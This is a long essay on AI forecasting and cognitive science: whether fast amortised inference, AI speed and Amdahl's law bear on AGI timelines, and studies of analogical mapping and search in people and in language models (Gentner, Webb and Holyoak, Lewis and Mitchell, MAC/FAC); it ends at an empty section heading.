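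Some kinds of recognition can take far fewer than a hundred steps. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. The viewers had never seen the pictures before, but their brains needed only about 150 milliseconds to decide, which allows about 15 steps of ten milliseconds each. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, then trained people on some of the photographs for three weeks. They categorized new scenes as quickly as the ones they knew well, so their speed came from having learned what animals look like in general, rather than from remembering particular pictures.

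The argument once gave people a reason to think AI was on the wrong track. It is a poor argument for a long timeline today, because language models also keep their knowledge in connections and do a lot of work in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, passes each token through 96 layers in turn. A layer contains several operations, so it isn't equivalent to a neuron's step, but the number of stages is similar. The rule also applies only to what people do in about a second, and someone who spends an hour on a crossword has time for 360,000 steps.

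### Reusing earlier conclusions

The hundred-step argument shows that some human inference must take few steps, but not how people manage it. Amortised inference is one explanation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is in use. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) applies it to programs that do a lot of computing in advance so that they can quickly answer a wide range of questions later.

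Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people do something similar. Most standard inference algorithms start from scratch each time, even if the same question comes up twice, but people often don't. For example, most viewers struggle with a well-known picture of black and white blotches until they realise it shows a dalmatian, but then they recognise the dog immediately whenever they see the picture again.

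In the experiments, participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top had a 50 percent chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70 percent chance if his immediate superior defected, and a 30 percent chance if the superior stayed loyal. Participants learned whether some officers had defected and had to guess whether another had.

Suppose, for example, that two lieutenants under the same captain have both defected. A disloyal captain makes this much more likely (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) than a loyal one does (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Before the news, the captain was as likely to be loyal as not, so the chance that he has defected is now 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. Someone who then has to judge the general can reuse this result:

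0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64

Someone who has not yet thought about the captain has to work through both levels.

In the first experiment, half of the 146 participants answered the simpler question before the harder one, and the other half answered it afterwards. Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer to the simpler question to predict their answer to the harder one. The predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.28 for people who had answered the simpler question first and at −0.11 for the others, and the second correlation was not significantly different from zero. In a second experiment, which timed the answers, people sped up more on the harder question if they had already seen the simpler one. The effects were modest, and the differences between the groups only just reached statistical significance. But the pattern is what reuse would produce, and it did not appear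 for a control question that had the same structure but no simpler question to build on. Reuse can also carry errors over, since anyone who misjudges the captain and reuses the result will misjudge the general too.

A language model names the capital of France in a similar way. The heavy computation happened during training, and the model needs only one pass through its layers to produce each token. It can also give quick, sensible first impressions of a legal clause or a chess position if its training text contained many similar cases. Like the chess master, it is less reliable when a case only looks familiar.

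However, people can add to their store at any time. Someone who works out the dalmatian picture today will recognise it next week. A language model's weights are fixed, so it can reuse today's conclusion only from its context window or from saved notes.

When a reasoning model works through a problem at length, it combines both kinds of inference. Each token is a quick judgement from stored knowledge, but the model writes these judgements down and builds on them, as Gershman and Goodman's participants built on their answer about the captain. Developers can also train a new model on an old one's worked solutions, so that the new model produces in a few tokens answers that used to take thousands. A chess player similarly turns calculation into intuition through practice, but the model's practice happens between versions rather than during use.

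### What the speed tests measured

Hendrycks and colleagues give a system one point for each of ten speed tests on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. The tests include finding a target in a text or image, copying a passage, doing simple sums, reacting to a signal, and closing all the tabs in a browser with a mouse. Unnecessary "thinking" counts towards the time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

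The two models failed the other seven tests for different reasons. GPT-4 could not process the images and sounds that several of those tests require. GPT-5 could, but it was slow. The unchanged score therefore does not reflect this progress. It also does not show how strong the models are on text, because they earn no extra points for exceeding human level.

Some of the failures have little to do with intelligence. In Der and Deary's study, the average 30-year-old reacted to a single signal in 290 milliseconds and chose between four in 539 milliseconds. For a model in a distant data centre, sending the request and reply over a network can use up much of that time. Other failures come from poor judgement about when to think. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about tasks that hardly need it. By contrast, the high scorers in Schirner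 and colleagues' study answered easy questions quickly and took longer over hard ones.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the gaps in speed, because the speed and cost of a given level of performance have improved dramatically every year. Khoja helped write the framework, so this is not an independent assessment, but it is plausible. Developers can run a model closer to the user, process images more efficiently, and train the model to answer easy questions directly. The seven missing points are about a sixth of the 43 by which GPT-5 falls short of a full score of 100, but gaining them may not require any new ideas. Systems newer than GPT-5 may already score some of them.

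A forecaster who thinks AI lacks fast inference may mean something else. If they mean expert intuition, models already have it in fields where they have seen enough examples. If they mean a person's ability to become competent in a new field after a few days of practice, the missing capacity is learning, which faster answers won't provide.

### Words per minute and minutes of thought

As rough figures, an adult reads 240 words per minute, speaks 150 and types 40. Output rates for language models vary widely with the model and the chip, so suppose that a model produces 100 tokens per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, which gives

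100 × 0.75 × 60 = 4,500 words per minute

The model writes about 19 times as fast as the adult reads, 30 times as fast as they speak, and more than 110 times as fast as they type. It could write an 80,000-word novel in 18 minutes, while the adult would need 33 hours to type one. Models take in text even faster than they produce it, because they can process all the tokens of a document in parallel. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as one measure of reading speed, the time a model takes to start its answer after receiving 100,000 tokens. That is about 75,000 words, which a person would need more than five hours to read.

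Long reasoning can cancel this advantage. Suppose the model writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 300-word answer, which takes another 400 tokens. The user waits 104 seconds, so the answer arrives at an effective rate of 173 words per minute, slightly faster than speech. If the working takes 50,000 tokens at the same execution speed, the rate falls to 36 words per minute, slower than the typist.

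The extra tokens also cost money. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 400-token answer costs less than half a cent when the model gives it directly. With 10,000 tokens of working, it costs about ten cents, or 26 times as much. That is worth paying if the working corrects a wrong diagnosis, but not if the user only wanted to know which of two numbers is larger. Extra working can help a lot on hard problems. Khoja and Hiscott point out that by 2025 the best models had reached gold-medal scores in international mathematics and programming competitions by thinking for hours. But a model that lacks a necessary fact may keep reasoning without getting closer to the answer.

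Developers can avoid some of the waiting by running several attempts side by side. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem, and the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Running ten attempts in parallel takes no longer than running one, but the user pays for all ten. This works well when a program can check the answers, as with many coding problems. Without a reliable check, the user can't tell which of the ten answers is right. The attempts may also share the same weakness, in which case the extra ones add little.

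Chips also trade speed against total output. Engineers distinguish latency, which is how long one user waits, from throughput, which is how many tokens the hardware produces for all users. A chip that serves many users at once usually has higher throughput, but each user waits longer. A company that wants one very fast researcher may therefore have to give up several slower ones.

### Whether faster thinking would bring AGI sooner

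So far the question has been whether slow AI systems are far from AGI. Some people argue in the other direction, that the speed of AI systems will itself shorten the wait, because they will speed up AI research. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do the thinking in AI research, such as designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, about as well as human researchers.
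2. They can do it much faster.
3. Thinking takes up a large part of the time that research takes.
4. What still separates current systems from AGI is something that research can supply, and faster research will supply it sooner.

If all four premises are true, AGI should arrive earlier than past progress suggests. The second premise is the easiest to accept, at least for work with text and code. The first is harder to accept. Language models already wrote faster than people in 2023, when GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, so speed was clearly not the only thing missing. The first premise is also in some tension with the conclusion, because a system that could do all the thinking of a good researcher would already have many of the capacities that AGI needs, leaving less of the wait to shorten.

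Even if the first two premises are true, the third limits how much difference they can make. The limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to computers with many processors. If a fraction f of the work runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged,

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments, such as training runs. If AI systems do the thinking 50 times faster, it takes 1.2 days instead of 60, but the experiments still take 40. The whole project then takes 41.2 days, which is about 2.4 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

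The answer depends much more on how researchers spend their time than on how fast the AI is:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

A forecaster who is unsure whether the share is 60 or 90 percent therefore has more to gain from finding out than from predicting the speed of future chips. The formula also assumes that researchers stop thinking while experiments run. If the 40 days of experiments already run alongside the 60 days of thinking, the project takes 60 days now and can't take less than 40, so the maximum speed-up is 1.5.

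A speed-up of 2.4 times would still matter a great deal. In the earlier example, three missing ideas arrived at an average rate of one per decade, so the mean wait for all three was 30 years. If all the research towards those ideas ran 2.4 times faster from today, the mean wait would be about 12 years. But this requires a strong form of the fourth premise. The wait shrinks by less if each idea is harder to find than the last, or if one of them comes from a field that AI systems have not sped up.

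People who expect faster progress have several replies to the Amdahl calculation. One is that a company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher and so pursue many projects at once. Each project might still take 41 days, but the company would finish more of them per year. Every project needs its own experiments, though, so a hundred projects need about a hundred times as much hardware as one. Copies also can't help much when each experiment has to be planned from the result of the last. And if the copies all have the same training, they may keep proposing the same ideas.

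Another reply is that AI researchers could use their speed to shorten the 40 days of experiments, by writing more efficient code or by testing ideas on smaller models. If experiments took 10 days, the project would take 11.2 days and run almost nine times faster. This exceeds the limit of 2.5 because that limit assumes experiments still take 40 days. But a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers would still have to run large experiments and wait for the results.

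AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. At 50 times human speed, they could put ten times as much thought into a project as people do and finish the thinking in 12 days. If the extra thought let them skip half of the experiments, the project would take 32 days, about three times faster than before. To do this, they would have to judge correctly which experiments are not worth running. Experienced scientists often make that judgement at a glance, based on years of seeing which ideas worked, so it requires amortised inference as well as execution speed. A fast system with poor judgement would skip useful experiments as readily as useless ones.

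## Drawing an analogy between two given cases

When a problem looks unlike any a scientist has met before, her experience helps less, but she may still make progress by comparing it with a case that works in the same way. Analogical mapping is matching the relations in one case to those in another when both are given. Finding a helpful case in memory is a different skill. Researchers have tested mapping in language models since 2022, and they still disagree about whether a high score means that a model can reason by analogy.

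### How structure-mapping works

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, divides what a person knows about a situation into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as "yellow" describes the sun. A relation connects two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. In an analogy, people carry relations from a familiar case to one they want to understand.

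Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Someone who understands the comparison has to do four things:

1. Pair the objects. The sun goes with the nucleus, and a planet goes with an electron.
2. Drop the attributes. The sun is yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
3. Carry the relations across. The sun attracts the planet and is more massive than it, and the planet revolves around the sun. So the nucleus attracts the electron and is more massive than it, and the electron revolves around the nucleus.
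4. Keep only the relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is also hotter than the planet, but people do not conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electron.

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same form, so there must be some other reason why people keep one and drop the other. Gentner's answer is the systematicity principle, a preference for relations that depend on each other. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. If the planet were hotter than the sun, the orbits would stay as they are. The equation for the force between the two bodies shows what is connected to what:

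F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

Here m is mass, a is acceleration, R is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The same force acts on both, so the lighter one accelerates more. The equation doesn't include temperature. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the expression for the force, but the rest has the same form. Gentner assumes that people often need only a vague sense of what depends on what, rather than the equation itself.

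Mapping can also produce new conclusions. Suppose a student knows that the nucleus attracts the electron, but not how the electron moves. She can take the causal relation

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

and swap in the parts of the atom:

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus)]

This is only a guess, and physicists later gave up the idea that electrons orbit like planets. Gentner therefore separates the rules that produce such inferences from the judgement of whether they are true.

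She also cites some evidence that people favour relations. When people explained comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, but not when they just described the objects. They also gave the highest ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most about relations.

### Lookalikes and familiar comparisons

Gentner calls the resemblance between a sunflower and the sun a mere appearance match, because they share attributes but no important relations. Another star with planets shares both attributes and relations with our solar system, so the two systems are literally similar. In an analogy, the two cases share relations but few attributes. The boundary between analogy and literal similarity is gradual because two cases with the same relations can have any number of attributes in common.

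A good test of mapping has to prevent people from passing it by matching surface features. One of Gentner's story problems, which researchers have since given to language models, is about a mule called Julius. He sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. Two other stories are about a girl called Cindy. In the first, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then tells herself that they are probably boring. Both stories contain a girl, some records, a low opinion of them and a disappointment, but only the first matches the story about Julius, because her suspicion is the reason she wants the records.

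People can also seem to map when they are only remembering. A student who says that the atom is like the solar system may have compared the two or read the sentence in a textbook. Language models are trained on far more textbooks than any student has read, so a correct answer to a well-known analogy is weak evidence that they can map. Researchers therefore write new problems, or change old ones so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

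### Whether analogy is the core of thought

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls analogy the core of cognition, using the word very broadly. On his view, someone who recognises an oddly shaped cup as a cup is drawing an analogy with cups they have seen before. Gentner and Markman (1997) give this some support in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, where they argue that people line up relations when they make ordinary judgements of similarity, as they do in analogy.

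The psychologist Keith Holyoak argues in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (2025) that the use of explicit relations, the kind people can think and talk about, separates human minds from those of other animals. People can see, for example, that blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth. In *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, he adds that analogy tests are among those that correlate most strongly with other tests of ability. But a strong correlation doesn't show that analogy is the source of the other abilities.

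A cognitive definition of AGI requires analogical mapping simply because adults can do it. To show that any broadly capable system needs it, Hofstadter or Holyoak would also have to establish that competence across many fields depends on mapping and that no other method could take its place.

The second claim, that analogy is necessary, is harder to establish. Holyoak himself says that ravens, dogs and chimpanzees use specialised abilities, which evolved for particular purposes, to succeed at tasks for which people would use analogy. A machine might likewise have many specialised skills, or it might know the general rule. A physicist who knows how central forces work can apply that knowledge directly to the atom, without thinking about the sun. Neither method helps much with a problem for which nobody has yet found the rule or built the skill, so new problems provide the best case that analogy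 is necessary.

What the claim implies for forecasts also depends on how broadly it defines analogy. If every act of recognition is an analogy, AGI certainly needs analogy, but language models already do a lot of it, so the claim gives no reason to expect AGI to take long. If analogy means mapping relations between very different cases, a model could lack that ability, and researchers can try to test for it.

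### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Many of these tests use letter strings, a format that Hofstadter introduced. A typical problem is:

a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m. They notice that the last letter, d, has changed to e, the next letter in the alphabet. They then pair d with l and make the same change. Someone who decides the rule is "replace the last letter with e" will answer i j k e. That rule fits the example equally well, but it reuses the letter e rather than the relation between d and e.

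In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds. If a student had a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, GPT-3 would have had a chance of about 64 percent.

They also wrote a new set of number puzzles, modelled on a standard intelligence test, in which the solver fills in the last cell of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 again did better than the average of 40 students, with odds of a correct answer 1.88 times as high, though the best student got everything right. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the problems that were hard for the students.

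GPT-3 did worse on Gentner's stories, where its odds of choosing correctly were 0.37 times those of 54 students. When the stories were about different things, as with the mule and the girl, its choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better in an early test. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training on these tasks. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later confirmed the main effects for the number puzzles with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download.

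Critics suspected that the models were relying on familiar material. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, asked solvers to use a made-up alphabet. It has the usual 26 letters in a new order, beginning with x y l k w b f z t n and ending with p d i c s e. A problem in this alphabet looks like this:

b f z t → b f z n
p d i c → ?

The letters b, f, z and t are neighbours in the new order, and n comes straight after t, so the last letter has changed to the next one, as in the ordinary problem. In the second string, the letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d. GPT-3 did poorly on most types of problem in the new alphabet, especially those that required skipping a letter, while people still did well.

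Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the problems more systematically. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. They also moved the blank in the number puzzles, replaced the digits with symbols, and swapped the order of the answers to the story problems. They recruited 263 people online for the letter strings, 301 for the number puzzles and 245 for the stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

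| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, average over all alphabets | 75 | 45 |
| Number puzzles, blank in the last cell | 72 | 81 |
| Number puzzles, blank in any cell | 77 | 48 |
| Number puzzles, symbols instead of digits | 70 | 79 |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78 | 100 |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78 | 72 |

When the blank moved, people's scores barely changed, but GPT-4's fell sharply. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine positions that Lewis and Mitchell checked, so the drop was not simply due to confusion about the task. The story results are weaker evidence because there were only 18 stories. People also did badly on harder letter strings, such as those that also reversed the order or doubled the letters. Their average fell to 36 percent with one such complication.

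Lewis and Mitchell had released their first letter-string results early in 2024, and the original team soon replied. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the new alphabets tested counting. To see how t relates to n, they said, a solver has to work out that t is ninth and n is tenth, and language models were known to count badly. So they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used code to look up the positions, which turned the problem above into

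6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10
21 22 23 24 → ?

The answer is 21 22 23 25, and the letter in position 25 is s.

In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 got 21.7 percent right without code. When it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people. The same system got 22.5 percent right when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 a little, but it still did worse than people.

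The gap with people closed, but in the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 problems wrong. It failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence with a wrong letter, although 16 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. It also failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, and in those nine it had not used code to check how far apart the letters were.

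Lewis and Mitchell reject the argument about counting. They point out that a person needs to know only which letter comes next, not that t is ninth. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, it was always right. But when Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it got only 10.8 percent of the questions right, even though the distance was at most two places. The two findings are compatible, because naming the letter after t when asked is easier than noticing, without being asked, that n comes after t.

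This suggests that GPT-4 often failed before it had any relations to map. Whether that counts as a failure of analogy depends on where analogy begins. Gentner's rules start from relations that a person already has in mind. Hofstadter designed letter strings partly to test whether a solver can find a useful description of the problem, and on that view Lewis and Mitchell are right to include these failures. Trouble with counting also can't explain the drop in the number puzzles, since moving the blank doesn't change the digits or the rules. One possible reason is that when the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the natural next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

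The comparison with people was also not quite fair, because GPT-4 could run code and the people couldn't. Burnell and colleagues would want both sides to have the same tools. But a forecaster who cares about what a whole system can do has less reason to mind that GPT-4 had help from a tool, since it decided by itself to use it.

### Reasoning models and the rules they state

These results are now dated. Both sides mostly asked for immediate answers from models that OpenAI had released by early 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work. A reasoning model can write out the new alphabet, check each pair of letters and correct itself before it answers.

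Later work has looked more closely at why a model gets an answer right. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each group of puzzles is about one concept, such as one thing being inside another. People did far better on the puzzles than the programs available in 2023.

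A system can solve such a puzzle for the wrong reason. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the shape that is inside another shape", but the inner shape happens to be red in every example. A system that relies on color, an attribute, instead of the relation between the shapes may infer the rule "keep the red shape". It will still get every example right, and the new grid too if the inner shape there is red.

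*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), from Mitchell's group, therefore asked three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers judged the rules by hand. When given the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did. With images, the models produced far fewer correct grids, yet many of their rules were still right. Accuracy alone overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

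Stated rules are imperfect evidence, since a model, like a person, may describe one rule and follow another. The human rules also came only from puzzles that people had solved, so they may make human understanding look better than it is. All three models date from 2025, and stronger models may rely less on shortcuts. Even so, the study gives better evidence about mapping than a score does, because stated rules can show whether an answer came from a relation or from an attribute that happened to work.

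Other recent work reaches similar conclusions, though much of its evidence comes from older models. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) finds that models still struggle to transfer analogies as robustly as people do. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reviews earlier tests on stories, in which models did well when the analogous story also looked similar and struggled when it didn't. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes analogies between images as a remaining weakness, partly based on failures from 2024. The results for text are more mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies that depended on word meanings, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not.

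Some researchers have looked inside the models for evidence of mapping. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) describes three stages. Suppose a model sees "cup fork cup" and then has to complete "lamp door". Parts of its early layers replace the words with placeholders, turning "cup fork cup" into A B A. Parts of the middle layers predict that the next placeholder is A, and parts of the later layers look up the word A now stands for, "lamp". This is close to what Gentner describes, because the pattern stays the same when the objects change.

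*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports something similar for stories. When a model correctly identified an analogy, its internal representations of the two stories lined up more closely, even though the stories shared few words. Both findings are evidence against the idea that models only ever repeat analogies from their training text. They don't show how reliably a model uses these mechanisms on difficult or unfamiliar problems.

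### What a wrong answer on a changed problem shows

If a model solves a problem but fails a changed version that needs the same reasoning, while people do equally well on both, its first score overstated its reasoning ability. Something the change removed, such as the familiar alphabet or the position of the blank, had been helping it. This matters at work, where new problems seldom come in the format of a test.

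A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. A model may misread the instructions, lose track of the letters, find the right rule but apply it badly, or never find a rule at all. It may have found a different rule that fits. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample of wrong answers to letter-string problems, 39 percent of people's answers followed a reasonable alternative rule, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing each step separately, as both sides did when they asked GPT-4 about the order of the letters.

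Failure on one altered version of a puzzle also does not show that the model had memorised the original answers. GPT-4's scores on the number puzzles fell when the blank moved but hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits. A model that had merely memorised puzzles with digits should have done badly with symbols.

Changing a problem may make it harder for everyone, so researchers need to test people on the same version. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they have little time, but not necessarily if they can think and revise. An immediate answer from GPT-4 is therefore a poor comparison for a person who can take several minutes, and a reasoning model is a fairer one.

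A wrong answer is also very weak evidence of how long the weakness will last. GPT-4 got 21.7 percent on these problems in 2024, but it caught up with people once Webb and colleagues let it run code, without a new theory of analogy.

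## Finding an analogy that nobody has pointed out

Tests of analogical mapping give the test-taker both cases to compare. A student asked in an exam to compare the atom with the solar system knows that the comparison is worth making, because the examiner chose it. In a laboratory, she would have to think of the solar system herself, which takes analogical search. Someone can be good at mapping and poor at search, and the same may be true of a language model.

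### The radiation problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the standard test problem. A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour and wants to destroy it with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

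In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same structure as the doctor's problem before they tried to solve it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a whole army can't. He divides his army, sends each group down a different road, and captures the fortress when they all arrive together. The table shows how many students found the matching solution to the doctor's problem, including a few who gave only part of it.

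| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorised with two others, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The most telling comparison is between the groups of 15 and 12. Both had memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, and could recall about three-quarters of its details. The only difference was that the experimenters told the second group that one of the stories might help, without saying which one or how. So the students who failed had the knowledge they needed, and most could probably have done the mapping, but they didn't make the connection. Twelve of the 15 said they had never thought of using the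 stories, and Gick and Holyoak think that probably only one of the 15 really noticed the analogy.

These groups are small, but later studies found similar results. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made people significantly better at producing the matching solution. Pedone et al. (2001) report that about 10 percent of people usually solve the problem with no story and 30 percent with a very dissimilar story but no hint, and that roughly another 50 percent solve it once they get the hint.

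People may be better at search than the experiments suggest. The students thought they were doing a memory test and then an unrelated problem, so they had little reason to connect the two. The order of the story and the problem may also matter. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people useful cues after they had got stuck on a problem, and they used the cues without being told to. But in an earlier experiment by Gick and Holyoak, 35 percent solved the problem when the story came after a first attempt, about the same as when it came before. On the other hand, the students had an easier search than someone with a real problem, who has to search decades of memories. They had read the story minutes earlier and had at most three to choose from.

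People do sometimes find an analogy that nobody has pointed out. One student said the problem reminded him of an advertisement about expensive lightbulbs, in which a company mended broken filaments by aiming lasers from many angles so that the glass stayed intact. This looks like a real case of analogical search, but he had also just read about the general, and Gick and Holyoak couldn't tell whether that story or the advertisement had given him the idea.

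*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses the radiation experiments to argue that people are poor at carrying solutions from one field to another. If so, a cognitive definition of AGI sets a low bar for finding analogies. An AI system that missed four out of five useful analogies would do about as well as the students who got no hint. An impact definition may set a much higher bar, because science doesn't depend on the typical person. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of noticing a connection, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will. A million copies of one model would share the same training, so their chances would be far from independent.

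### Why the search is hard

A person who knows n facts can pair them in

n(n − 1) / 2

ways. For a million facts, that is about 500 billion pairs. Someone who considered one pair per second without sleeping would need almost 16,000 years. If the useful idea combines three facts, there are about 170 quadrillion combinations.

The doctor's search is much smaller because his problem is already one half of the pair, and he needs to compare it with only a million memories. A scientist with a definite question therefore has a far easier task than one who hopes to notice a connection between any two things she knows.

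Even a million comparisons are too many to do carefully, so a mind or a machine needs a quick way to discard most of them. It can compare wording and subject matter quickly, but comparing the relations that make an analogy useful is slow. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* points out that the most useful case may share almost no surface features with the problem.

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone maker that is considering keeping ownership of its drones and charging customers for each hour of flight. Many managers would think first of razors and blades, since both businesses combine a durable product with regular payments. But a razor company makes its profit on the blades, while the drone company would probably have to pay for spare parts and repairs itself. Fewer managers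 would think of Rolls-Royce, which is a better analogy because it charges for jet engines by the hour and bears the cost when they break down.

### A cheap filter and a careful match

Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, built a computer model of how people might search their memories. The name is short for "many are called but few are chosen", as Gentner and Forbus explain in an earlier paper, also called *MAC/FAC*. The model works as follows:

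1. It stores each memory as a set of logical statements, such as "the sun attracts the planet".
2. It counts how often each relation or attribute appears in the memory, and keeps the list of counts.
3. When a new problem arrives, it makes the same kind of list and calculates how similar that list is to each stored one.
4. It keeps the memory with the highest score, along with any that score within 10 percent of it.
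5. It runs a full structural match, of the kind Gentner described, on those few memories, and returns the best.

To calculate the similarity in step 3, the model multiplies the two counts for each item, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists. In the paper's descriptions of the solar system and the atom, both lists include "attracts", "revolves around", "cause", "greater" and "mass", while only one has "temperature" and only the other has "charge". The score is

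14 / √(24 × 17) ≈ 0.69

where 1 would mean that the two lists had the same proportions. This takes very little computing, so the model can do it for every memory at once.

The counts leave out who did what to whom. "The strike caused the shortage" and "the shortage caused the strike" contain the same items, so they get a perfect score even though cause and effect are reversed. The structural match can reject a mistake like this, but it can't recover a good analogy that the filter has already discarded. The doctor's problem involves rays and tissue, while the general's story involves soldiers, roads and mines, so an irrelevant story about a hospital could easily score higher than the general's.

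People seem to make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment that Forbus and colleagues used to test the model, people read 32 stories. About a week later, they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. When a new story resembled an old one both on the surface and in its deeper structure, they recalled the old one 56 percent of the time. The figure was 53 percent when only the surface was similar and 12 percent when only the structure was. Yet when they later rated the pairs, they recognised that the surface matches were poor guides for drawing conclusions.

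The model found the right story in 100, 89 and 67 percent of these three kinds of cases. Forbus and colleagues wanted to reproduce the order, and they did. The model's much higher scores are less impressive, because it had only 18 stories in memory and was tested without a week's delay. The researchers also translated the stories into logic themselves, using a shared vocabulary. In these tests, the model matches relations only if they have the same name, so it would miss the link between "dividing" an army and "splitting" a beam unless somebody had used one word for both. Much of the difficulty of analogical search may lie in finding a description that fits both cases, which the researchers had already done here.

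Forbus and colleagues cite evidence that experts, and people who study the original material closely, are reminded of structural matches more often. Relying on surface similarity is still usually sensible. Someone who gets on an unfamiliar bicycle, for example, benefits from remembering other bicycles.

### Embeddings, recall and trial and error

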